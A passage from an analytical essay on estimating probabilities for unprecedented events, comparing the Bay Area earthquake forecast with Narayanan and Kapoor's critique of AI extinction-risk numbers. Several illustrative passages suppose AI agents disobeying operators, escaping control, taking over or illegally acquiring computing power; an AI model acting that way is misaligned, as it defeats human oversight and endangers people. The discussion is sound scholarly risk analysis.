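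They began with records of past earthquakes. Instruments for measuring earthquakes were not widely used until around 1900, and accounts of damage in northern California are patchy before 1850. To go further back, geologists dig trenches across faults and look for old ruptures. A trench at El Cerrito showed evidence of between four and seven large earthquakes on the Hayward Fault in 2,200 years. That is one every 310 to 550 years, so even this count is uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

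The group then used a physical model. The two plates that meet in the region slide past each other about 1.5 inches a year, which builds up strain on the faults. Earthquakes release most of it, and slow creep releases some. On the San Gregorio Fault, a buried stream channel has shifted about 1,000 feet in 80,000 years, or 0.15 inches a year. If scientists know how fast a fault builds up strain and how much an earthquake releases, they can calculate how often earthquakes must occur in the long run.

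The average time between earthquakes does not show when the next one is due. Suppose a fault builds up an inch of strain a year and each earthquake releases 100 inches, so earthquakes come every 100 years on average. If an earthquake is equally likely in any year, the chance is 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years. If earthquakes instead come exactly 100 years apart, the chance over the next 30 years is 100% if the last one was 80 years ago and zero if it was 40 years ago.

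| Assumption about timing | Last earthquake 40 years ago | Last earthquake 80 years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in any year | 26% | 26% |
| Exactly every 100 years | 0% | 100% |
| Half the weight on each assumption | 13% | 63% |

The USGS group used more realistic models, in which strain builds up steadily but the timing and size of earthquakes vary. It still had to choose between statistical models and decide where one fault segment ends and the next begins. The members weighted each option and included all of them in the calculation. For earthquakes on minor or unknown faults, they used the historical rate directly. The 70% therefore combines records, physical models and the members' judgments.

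Including every option prevents one bad choice from determining the whole result. USGS said the process helped make the probabilities reliable. But the process does not show that the weights are right, and a reader who sees only the 70% cannot tell how much that figure depends on the weights.

### Freedman and Stark's objections

The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark examined the forecast in 2003. They considered it particularly careful and ambitious, but thought both the 70% and the 10-point margin were shaky. They described it as mixing geological maps, rules of thumb, expert opinion, physical and statistical models, simulations and several types of data, and their main concern was what the resulting number meant.

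The earthquake probability for 2000 to 2030 was hard to read as a long-run frequency, because nobody can repeat those years. Reading it as a degree of belief raised the question of whose. One member of the group might have thought that earthquakes recur regularly and another that they occur at random, and the weighted result need not match either opinion. Freedman and Stark preferred to treat the probability as part of a mathematical model. Scientists would then have to show that the model corresponds to real earthquakes before anyone relied on the number.

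Stark developed two of the objections in his 2022 paper. One is that a rate is not automatically a probability. If one person in a group of 100 will die next year, it does not follow that each person has a 1% chance of dying. For example, if a killer has already decided to shoot the tallest person, nothing about the choice is random. Similarly, if a region has had one magnitude 8 earthquake per century, it does not follow that there is a 1% chance of another each year.

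A person who doesn't know the killer's rule, or how tall the others are, could still reasonably be 1% confident of being the victim. Stark accepts that degrees of belief may work for personal bets, but he asks why anyone else should rely on them. His objection therefore applies most strongly to someone who presents a degree of belief as a measured property of the Earth.

The other objection is to combining uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to ignorance. Stark compares this to weighing an object on a scale, then thinking hard about how much it weighs, and treating the two results as equally good measurements. An actuary could answer that a credibility formula gives each source its own weight, so the two need not count equally. But insurers can correct a poor weight as new claims arrive, while forecasters in the Bay region may wait decades for the next large earthquake to check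 theirs.

Freedman and Stark advised residents to secure their homes, store food and water, and largely ignore the forecast. This advice is sensible for a family, because bolting a house to its foundations is worthwhile whether the chance of a large earthquake is 40% or 70%. It is less helpful to people who write building codes, because American codes generally require buildings to withstand shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, and somebody has to estimate that chance. Stark would rather start with a budget and ask how best to spend $10 million on strengthening a structure. This works for one building, but a government dividing money between San Francisco and a city with fewer earthquakes still needs at least a rough comparison of their risks.

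### Can anyone test such a forecast?

Defenders of earthquake forecasts can answer that a combined number is still testable. EARTH Magazine's *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work* compares hazard maps to weather forecasts, which people trust more if they have usually been right. If scientists gave 50 separate regions a 70% chance of a large earthquake, about 35 of them should have one. If only 20 did, the forecasts would almost certainly have been too high. The test is the same whether the 70% came from trench studies, models or opinions.

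One region gives much less information. Suppose a rival forecaster had put the chance for the Bay region at 40%. An earthquake before 2030 would be 1.75 times as probable under the official forecast as under the rival's, and a quiet period would be half as probable. Neither result would be strong evidence for one forecast over the other. No earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more struck the region in the first 25 years of the period, which had a 37% chance of happening under the official forecast if the yearly risk was constant.

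Stark cites three destructive earthquakes in places that hazard maps had shown as relatively safe. This is worrying, but hard to interpret without knowing how many other places were shown as safe and how long they went without a destructive earthquake. Even with perfect maps, a large earthquake would sometimes occur in a low-risk area. Stark also says a simple rule, which predicts another earthquake near any recent large one, works quite well. But the rule mainly captures the clustering of earthquakes over short periods, and it doesn't estimate how likely a city is to have the first one in the next 30 years.

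Researchers can also test parts of a forecast. USGS reported that its models of earthquake recurrence closely matched the worldwide pattern, which is some evidence for those models but not for the weights or the final number. *Can damage observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) earthquake challenge ESHM20* (2024) similarly argues that the predictions of Europe's official hazard and risk models still need testing, even though scientists have already tested the individual components.

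The official figure has changed as scientists have revised the inputs. The next working group considered several models of timing, including one in which the chance never varies and another that adjusts the long-run rate for how active the region has been recently. USGS reported that the group gave a 62% chance for 2003 to 2032. The official figure has since risen to 72% for 2014 to 2043. Both figures are within the original margin of 60% to 80%, although the periods differ.

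### Keeping the sources visible

Because the shuttle estimates were kept separate, anyone could compare 1 in 25 with 1 in 100,000, see that something was wrong and ask for an explanation, as the safety panel did. But the separation also let NASA's managers choose the most convenient figure and dismiss the others as a different kind of number, and nobody made them explain why their judgment was so far from the record.

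The earthquake scientists did have to reconcile their sources, and their forecast used much more of the available evidence than any one method could. But combining the sources hid their disagreements. In the invented example with an earthquake 80 years ago, a reader can't tell from the combined figure of 63% that one model gives 26% and the other 100%. A reader who knows the weights can change them. Putting three-quarters of the weight on random timing, for example, lowers the answer to about 45%.

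In both cases, people could distinguish the sources of evidence more easily than the finished estimates. An analyst can mark one input as a count from a trench and another as a colleague's opinion, but the 70% combines them, so no single label fits it. It is more useful to show how far the 70% moves when one input changes.

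## What does the 2024 essay on AI extinction risk mean by its three categories?

Many people put a number, known as "p(doom)", on the chance that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. They have no evidence as direct as the trenches and launch records used to forecast earthquakes and rocket failures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

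In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor considered whether governments should act on such numbers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not simply reject.
2. If the justification depends on a probability, somebody has to be able to explain that probability to a sceptic.
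3. There are "only three known ways" to convince the sceptic: inductive, deductive and subjective estimation.
4. None of them works for extinction by AI.
5. Governments should therefore not base policy on these probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking mainly of restrictions on the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Such restrictions would hurt people who would benefit from the models. Narayanan and Kapoor did not object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies using them privately. Unlike someone who only publishes a forecast, a government that bans something owes people a reason.

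### Inductive estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor call an estimate inductive when it rests on past observations. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of drivers in the same city, and can narrow the group by age or type of car. They suggest that the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records the insurer uses, which is accurate enough for insurance.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is ever clearly correct, and that the difference between cars and AI is one of degree. A class is more useful the more closely the process behind its records resembles the process behind the event. Even for a Greek exit from the euro, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock could list possible classes, including failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. For extinction by AI, people have tried the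 extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A reader commenting on the essay at AI as Normal Technology, the authors' newsletter, proposed another class, meetings between peoples with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. These cases are some evidence of what a more powerful AI might do to people, but not of whether such an AI will exist. Many of the weaker peoples lost their independence without dying out, so the class would give a higher probability for conquest than for extinction.

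### Sherlock Holmes's two-thirds chance

A deductive estimate comes from a model of the world that people trust enough to calculate from, even when there are no past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate it with Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, in which Sherlock Holmes says the betting is "exactly two to one" that he can help the police catch a criminal that night.

The criminal, Beppo, once hid a stolen pearl in one of six wet plaster busts of Napoleon. He then went to prison, and the factory sold the busts. After his release he smashed three of them without finding the pearl. He has now smashed a fourth, which belonged to a Mr Harker, and Holmes does not know whether the pearl was inside. Before that night, the pearl could have been in any of the three remaining busts, and Holmes has no reason to favour one over another. So there is a 1/3 chance that Beppo has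 found the pearl and a 2/3 chance that he is still looking.

Holmes's theory about the pearl explains why Beppo is smashing busts, but Holmes gets the odds by counting the busts. They are equally possible cases, like the faces of Bernoulli's die.

However, 2/3 is only the chance that Beppo is still looking. To catch him, Holmes also needs him to come that night and to choose the bust in Chiswick, in west London, before the one in Reading. Holmes calls the choice of London obvious. He expects Beppo to hurry because of the murder he committed at Harker's house, and he has planted a false theory in the newspaper to make Beppo feel safe. If Holmes were 90% sure of the night and 90% sure of the place, the chance of an arrest would be

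2/3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.54

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the exact figure depends on assuming Beppo is otherwise entirely predictable. So their example of a pure deduction requires two judgments about how a frightened man will behave. Holmes credits "inductive reasoning" for his success in tracing the pearl.

### The asteroid estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor consider asteroid impact an exception among extinction risks, because scientists can estimate its probability. They describe the method as a combination of induction and deduction:

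1. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can count how often these occur.
2. They model how the frequency falls as the energy of the impact rises, and extend the relationship to impacts larger than any they have observed.
3. They calculate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and ruin world agriculture. This step uses data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics.

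Suppose, with invented figures, that an impact of at least one kiloton happens once a year, and that impacts become eight times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy. If a global catastrophe takes 100 million kilotons, which is eight tenfold increases, it happens once in 8⁸ years, or about 17 million. If impacts become only six times rarer with each increase, it happens once in about 1.7 million years. A fairly small error in the slope therefore changes the result tenfold. With the original slope, lowering the energy needed for a catastrophe by a factor of ten makes it eight times more frequent.

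The estimate is still much better supported than any for AI, because astronomers can keep checking the slope against new observations. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, treats this as the main difference between the two risks. Routine data on orbits move scientists with different starting assumptions towards a similar answer, even though nobody has seen an asteroid of that size hit the Earth.

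For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor found only partial attempts at a model. Several researchers had estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain and making further assumptions about how much computing a brain does. Narayanan and Kapoor considered these assumptions far more tenuous than the ones about asteroids. The calculation also covers only the arrival of the AI, not whether people would lose control of it.

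The essay adds that even a credible model would not be enough, because no model can give the probability that it is wrong, and a forecaster who allows for that possibility is guessing. This is true, but the asteroid estimate has the same weakness. Kaplan and Garrick's extra line for unlisted accidents also needed a figure that no calculation could supply, and engineers did not conclude that the rest of the list was worthless.

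### Subjective estimates and missing explanations

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster without a reference class or a theory has only "subjective probabilities", which they define as guesses based on the forecaster's judgment. They argue that such a guess still needs an inductive or deductive basis to be worth anything, and that calling it subjective only spares the forecaster from explaining it. They allow that an unexplained estimate may have a good basis, since people often cannot put their intuitive reasoning into words, but an estimate with no basis is made up.

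On this account, calling an estimate "subjective" means that its explanation is missing rather than that it rests on a third kind of evidence. This is partly right, since a dam engineer who had simply adopted the failure record could have told the council that the estimate came from it.

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate can still point to a record of accurate forecasts. That record is an inductive reason to trust the estimate, because the forecaster's past predictions serve as a reference class for the next one. Roger Cooke weighted his experts on the same basis. Narayanan and Kapoor's three ways of convincing a sceptic therefore reduce to two, induction and deduction, applied either to the event or to the person forecasting it.

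Their account fits less well when a forecaster explains everything and the sceptic is still unconvinced. One reader at AI as Normal Technology broke the danger into five steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone builds an AI with general human-level ability this century | 95% |
| Developers build powerful AI agents before it is easy to make them safe | 65% |
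| Some of these agents end up with harmful goals | 20% |
| Such agents are able to take over | 50% |
| No well-behaved AI stops them | 15% |

The product is just under 1%. The explanation is complete and has the form of an event tree, but all five inputs are judgments. Tripling the third and fifth inputs would raise the product to about 8%. Another reader objected that there are many AI companies and many ways for things to go wrong, so a single chain leaves out part of the risk. The *Reactor Safety Study* faced the same criticism, but it had counts of pump and valve failures for many of its inputs.

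### The 2022 tournament

To show how much subjective estimates vary, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It included specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

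| Group | Lower quarter of answers ends at | Median | Upper quarter starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

In 2023 the organisers brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned about it, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Few of them changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. They also read the written reasons from the tournament and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

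The organisers have since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems achieved on four tests, and specialists had given 24.6%. One of these was a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

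Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who puts any stock in the figures to prefer the superforecasters', because past research had found that specialists forecast less well. These results weaken that claim, since the superforecasters showed no such advantage. But the results support another of the essay's claims. The participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so a reader could not use that accuracy to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

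Later estimates have not converged. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay, gives a mean of about 14% among surveyed AI researchers, with individual answers from 0 to 99%. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2026 survey of 272 experts on a broader question. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Those are also judgments, but people can check them fairly soon. If the 18 risks were independent and each exactly 10%, the chance of avoiding all of them for five years would be about 15%. In practice the risks probably overlap, which would make avoiding all of them more likely.

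### Can scoring reveal an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record could show that a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it. G does too, but never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and F and G forecast different events.

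F is the better forecaster, but by their calculation F needs about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, which penalises forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. F needs about a trillion under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower Brier scores are better.

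The numbers are this large mainly because F and G forecast different events. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the expected squared-error score of someone who says q when the true probability is p:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part comes from chance and is the same for everyone who answers the question. If an event has an 80% chance, anyone who says 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, so luck makes a difference of 0.6. If an event's true probability is 0.5%, and F says 0.5% while G says 1%, F's average advantage is (0.01 − 0.005)², or 0.000025. Luck on the ordinary events hides this advantage if F and G answer different questions, but it cancels if they answer the same ones, because they then get identical scores on every event above 1%.

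Only the events below 1% then matter. On these, F gains a little when the event doesn't happen and loses more on the rare occasions when it does. F gains about 0.000033 per question on average, but chance typically moves the difference by about 0.00058. Over 1,000 such questions, the average gains add up to 0.033. The variation from chance grows only with the square root of the number of questions, to about 0.018, because gains and losses partly cancel. F is then ahead about 95% of the time.

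| Forecasts needed for a 95% chance that F outscores G | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | about a trillion | about a hundred million |
| Same questions | about 100,000 | about 140,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,000 | about 1,400 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that such exaggeration is "empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong. Larger exaggerations are even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened.

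But 1,000 questions about very unlikely events is far more than an ordinary tournament offers, since Aldous puts the usual size at roughly 100 questions. His simulations show how much luck affects the results even when everyone answers the same questions. In one, 300 contestants ranged from perfect to typically 30 percentage points off, and the winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate. Aldous assumes that contestants make independent errors, but real forecasters' errors are not independent because they read the same news.

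Better scoring would also not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that a good record on one kind of question may not make a forecaster reliable on another. An excellent record on elections is no reason to believe someone who announces that aliens will land within a year. A thousand well-judged forecasts of unlikely coups and bankruptcies might be equally poor evidence that a forecaster is right about AI.

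They also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% before the event happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the upper end of a range. In a note they say more precisely that the rules reward reporting the mean of the range. If a forecaster is equally confident in 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the mean is about 1 in 200, which is close to the higher figure. That mean follows from the forecaster's own beliefs, by the same averaging that Kaplan and Garrick used for the pump, so reporting it is not an exaggeration. Their concern about who becomes a forecaster is harder to dismiss, since people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up the subject.

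### Replies to the essay

Hickman (2024) answered the essay within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, disclosing that she worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website. She argued that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers are clearer than words such as Narayanan and Kapoor's "negligible". Her main evidence was a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. This shows that forecasters can sensibly update their judgments about an unusual event in response to news. But it is only one case, and it involves the kind of short-term political question on which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works.

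Another of her examples shows that numbers make it possible to catch inconsistent estimates, an advantage she did not mention. She imagines someone who gives AI extinction a one in a million chance, and a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, she suggests, this person might raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. But by Bayes' theorem, an event with a 1% chance can raise another probability at most a hundredfold, so the new estimate should not exceed 1 in 10,000. This mistake would have been impossible to find if the person had only said "very unlikely" before the attack and "somewhat less unlikely" after it.

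Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* had defended probabilities for one-off events before the essay appeared. He argued that a probability need not show how much someone knows, as with Keynes's two urns, and that anyone who wants to know can ask. He also thought that a person who knows nothing about AI should say 50%, and that people give lower figures because they do know something, for example that no technology has yet destroyed the world. But the 50% depends on how that person divides up the possibilities, as with Carnap's coloured balls.

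Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they largely agree with him. They do not think it is wrong in principle to give a unique event a probability. Their argument, which they call "empirical", is that forecasts of AI extinction are currently unreliable and lack justification, though in theory this could change. This concession matters because it separates them from von Mises and means that somebody could answer them with better evidence, without first settling what a probability is.

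Cosmos Institute was more critical in 2026, arguing that a probability is useful only if evidence can correct it, and that p(doom) fails because no outcome would prove a 30% estimate wrong. The same is true of any probability for a single event, including the official forecast for the San Francisco Bay. Cosmos Institute's stronger point is that researchers can check what it calls proximate estimates, such as how often a safety technique fails in tests, but have no tested model for deriving a chance of extinction from them.

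By 2026 researchers could draw on published records of AI incidents and safety tests, which supply frequencies for some steps short of extinction. If an AI agent breaks its instructions in 40 of 1,000 test runs, testers have a rate of 4% for that agent, those tasks and those safeguards. Lists of incidents are less useful, because a count of harmful cases gives no rate unless someone also knows how often people used the systems without harm. Test rates could replace a guess about whether an agent will misbehave in a test, but they would not show whether a more capable agent could take over or whether anyone could stop it. A developer may also retire the tested system within months.

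More records may not bring people's estimates closer together either. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that another year without disaster fits the views of optimists and pessimists about equally well. That is too sweeping, because five quiet years would count against a pessimist who gave a 90% chance of extinction within that time, though not against one who expects the danger in the 2060s. The paper also argues that some news moves the two sides in opposite directions. If an AI finds a large number of security flaws, a pessimist may conclude that its abilities are outpacing human control, while an optimist expects the warning to lead to better regulation. The paper proposes that both sides agree beforehand on an observable warning sign, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power, and on which way it should move their estimates.

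Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in the essay that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. Several readers at AI as Normal Technology objected, asking how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They had promised to argue the point in a later essay. They also held that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof, so they left aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger. A government that follows their advice and chooses policies that help even if the risk is negligible does not need an estimate of the risk to justify those policies. But when it considers an expensive precaution that is worthwhile only if the danger is real, it is in the same position as the town council with its £200,000 repair.

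## How far does the 2024 version depart from the older ones?

Tonn and Stiefel examined how people estimate the risk of human extinction before Narayanan and Kapoor did. In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013), they complained that researchers and commissions had called the risk high without using a rigorous method. They compared seven methods, none of which consists of counting past cases, since nobody has a record of human extinctions.

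In one of them, evidential reasoning, a person states how strongly each piece of evidence supports survival and how strongly it supports extinction, and can leave the rest unassigned. For example, someone might think that people's ability to adapt gives a 30% probability of surviving the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability of dying out, leaving 60% unassigned. In the terms Lohn later used for AI, the belief in extinction is 10% and its plausibility is 70%. Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods.

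### Ten methods and their ratings

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard, including the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. They grouped ten methods into four families and rated each method informally.

| Family | Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
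|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Doomsday argument and similar | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Modelling | Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Modelling | Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Modelling | Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Modelling | Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Subjective | One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
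| Subjective | Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured | Weighted averages of opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured | Enhanced elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured | Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The doomsday argument uses no evidence about any particular danger. Suppose humans have existed for 200,000 years, and a person alive today is equally likely to be living at any point in all of human history. Then there is a 2.5% chance that at least 97.5% of that history is over, which would leave at most about 5,100 years. Another version gives a 20% chance that humanity won't survive the next century.

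A toy model is a simple calculation from past data. For instance, an analyst can estimate the chance that influenza research starts a pandemic by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that it then escapes. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used this model and got a result that differed from Ron Fouchier's, which used the same model, by a factor of more than ten million. A Bayesian network extends a fault tree by letting the analyst enter how the failure of one part changes the chance that another fails.

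Past data can also mislead when an event is rare. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that a 100-year record contains no impact. Beard and colleagues therefore favour counting near misses too. Living people's records also can't include human extinction, however likely it was.

Surveys have a different problem, because multiplying the median answers to two questions may not give the median of the experts' overall estimates. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone builds a superintelligent AI, and the chance that it would then cause extinction. One says 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the last 50% and 50%. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives a 25% chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%.

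Beard and colleagues found no method best overall. They thought researchers should use structured methods more, especially enhanced elicitation, which trains experts or lets them compare reasons before they give a final answer. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers. Beard and colleagues particularly recommended a more structured approach for AI. About 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion.

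Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American research group, replied in the journal *Futures*. His summary for GCRI, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, begins with the problem that the most severe catastrophes have never happened. In the reply, he divided the probability of such a catastrophe into the chance of an initial event and the chance that the survivors fail to cope with it. If nuclear war has a 20% chance of happening and a 10% chance of ending civilisation if it does, the combined probability is 2%. Records of nuclear near misses help in estimating the 20% but are of little use for the 10%.

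Baum also argued that methods that give better results are harder to use. The ratings mostly support this, although weighted averages of opinions are both hard to use and poorly rated. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off but thought researchers could easily improve on both counts. In their survey, they had complained that many researchers did not explain their reasoning or state their uncertainty, although doing so takes little extra work.

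### Five points of comparison

These surveys already treated extinction estimates as coming from different methods, each with its own weaknesses. The table compares the 2024 essay with the longer tradition.

| Point | Older practice | The 2024 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Name for estimates from past records | "Statistical", for Frank Knight | "Inductive", which Carnap had used for the support that evidence gives a claim |
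| Calculation without a record of the event | Symmetry for Bernoulli and Knight, causal models for engineers | Both, under the name "deductive" |
| Judgment | Evidence that regulators collect by a documented procedure | A guess that the forecaster has not explained |
| Combining the kinds | Normal | Accepted for asteroids, but mostly each kind on its own |
| Purpose | Mainly to describe or choose a method | To test whether a government can justify a policy |

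The change in the meaning of "inductive" is confusing. Carnap would have called a juror's opinion that the defendant is probably innocent an inductive probability, while Narayanan and Kapoor would call it subjective. But the change does little harm, because people ordinarily use "induction" for reasoning from observed cases to new ones, and Carnap's calculations about balls drawn from an urn were reasoning of that kind.

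"Subjective" has caused more confusion. Beard and colleagues used it for the interpretation of probability as degree of belief and then, later in the same chapter, for a family of methods. Narayanan and Kapoor are more consistent, using it only for estimates that rest on a forecaster's judgment.

### What counts as a deductive estimate?

Holmes's odds on the pearl depend on symmetry between the busts, while the asteroid estimate depends on a physical account of impacts. Putting both in one class hides a difference in how they can go wrong. Symmetry gives the right odds only if the cases are equally possible, and if they are not, the analyst seldom has any way to improve the answer. A causal model can start with rough figures, which the analyst can then replace one at a time.

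The doomsday argument shows how little symmetry alone can add to the debate about AI. Its estimate uses no facts about AI, so nothing we learn about AI can change it.

Causal models are more promising, and a few existed before 2024. Beard and colleagues cite a 2017 fault tree for artificial superintelligence by Baum, Anthony Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy, whose inputs came at least partly from opinion. So it is an exaggeration to say that nobody has a model, though Narayanan and Kapoor did acknowledge attempts at parts of one. Their better objection is that the assumptions are too weak to support the result. This is a matter of degree, since reactor engineers also relied on judgment for some inputs.

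Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize subjective estimates for varying by orders of magnitude. The influenza researchers' estimates differed far more, even though both sides had laboratory records and the same model. Wide disagreement is a good reason to distrust a figure, but it doesn't show that the figure came from judgment alone.

### Can a procedure improve a guess?

Some forecasters agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about their own numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, has put the risk at between 10% and 20%. Axios reports that he also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

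The nuclear regulator dealt with unexplained guesses by drawing out the reasons behind them, and David Manheim's interviews on pandemics show how this can work. As Beard and colleagues describe it, Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They disputed whether this could ever happen. He pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had them consider what properties such a disease would need. Most then gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. One still thought such a disease was impossible, but explained that public health measures would always stop it. Other people can check that claim against the history of epidemics, which they could not do with an unexplained probability of zero.

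In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor are close to the regulators on documentation. They too ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence. They praise the 2022 tournament for its transparency and tell policymakers to ignore surveys that report only an average of researchers' answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the regulators about what a procedure can achieve. They argue that no amount of training will produce good forecasts where there is little useful evidence. Beard and colleagues note a similar warning from the decision analyst Granger Morgan, who advised against asking experts about very ambiguous subjects on which there may be no reliable expertise.

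The 2022 tournament came close to testing the structured approach that Beard and colleagues had recommended two years earlier. Its participants' estimates stayed far apart, ranging from close to zero to 12%. The earthquake committee had wanted a fair picture of specialists' views rather than agreement, and this spread may provide one, though it is disappointing for anyone who expected discussion to bring the estimates together. It can represent the specialists' views accurately even if none of them knows the answer.

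Lohn offers a way to discount an expert's opinion according to how reliable the expert is. Suppose an expert is 20% certain that AI will cause a catastrophe and 80% certain that it won't. An analyst who considers the expert 30% reliable can multiply both figures by 0.3, which leaves 6% for a catastrophe, 24% against one and 70% for ignorance. The 30% resembles an actuary's credibility factor, but actuaries have claims records to help set theirs, and nobody has comparable records for experts on extinction.

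### Testing each kind alone

IEC/ISO 31010 lets analysts mix the three kinds of probability, as insurers and engineers usually did. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a mixture for asteroid risk, and say that intuition may combine induction and deduction. For AI, however, they reject each kind separately and hardly consider what a combination could do.

Suppose, for example, that extinction by one route requires an AI to disobey its operators, then escape their control, and then kill everyone. Researchers use tests to estimate a 10% chance that it disobeys, and a model of the safeguards to estimate a 10% chance that it then escapes. They can only guess at the chance of the last step, and their guesses range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Multiplying the three chances puts the probability of extinction by this route between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200.

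The last step accounts for all of that 500-fold range. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because good evidence about two steps cannot make up for having none about the other. But the evidence about those two steps also limits the risk by this route to at most 1 in 100, whatever the probability of the last step. Guessing the whole probability at once would set no such limit.

People who favour combining methods disagree about how to do it. Tonn and Stiefel wanted to show the results of every method to a panel of experts, who would then give an overall assessment. Beard and colleagues feared that this would make different approaches too much alike and lose some of their insights. They preferred to let each research team choose the method that suited its problem. A government choosing a policy would still need some way to combine the teams' results.

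### From sorting methods to justifying policies

The largest departure is in purpose. The work of Tonn and Stiefel, that of Beard and colleagues, and the international standard were meant mainly to help analysts choose a method. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a government may restrict people's freedom because of the resulting probability, which is a question in political philosophy as well as statistics.

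The 2024 version departs only partly from the older ones. Beard and colleagues' ratings for usefulness already took account of whether non-scientists would find a result credible, and Frank Knight classified probabilities to explain profit, not to help analysts. Knight and Keynes also doubted that unique cases have objective or calculable probabilities, so Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about such numbers is old, though their rule about what governments may do with them is newer.

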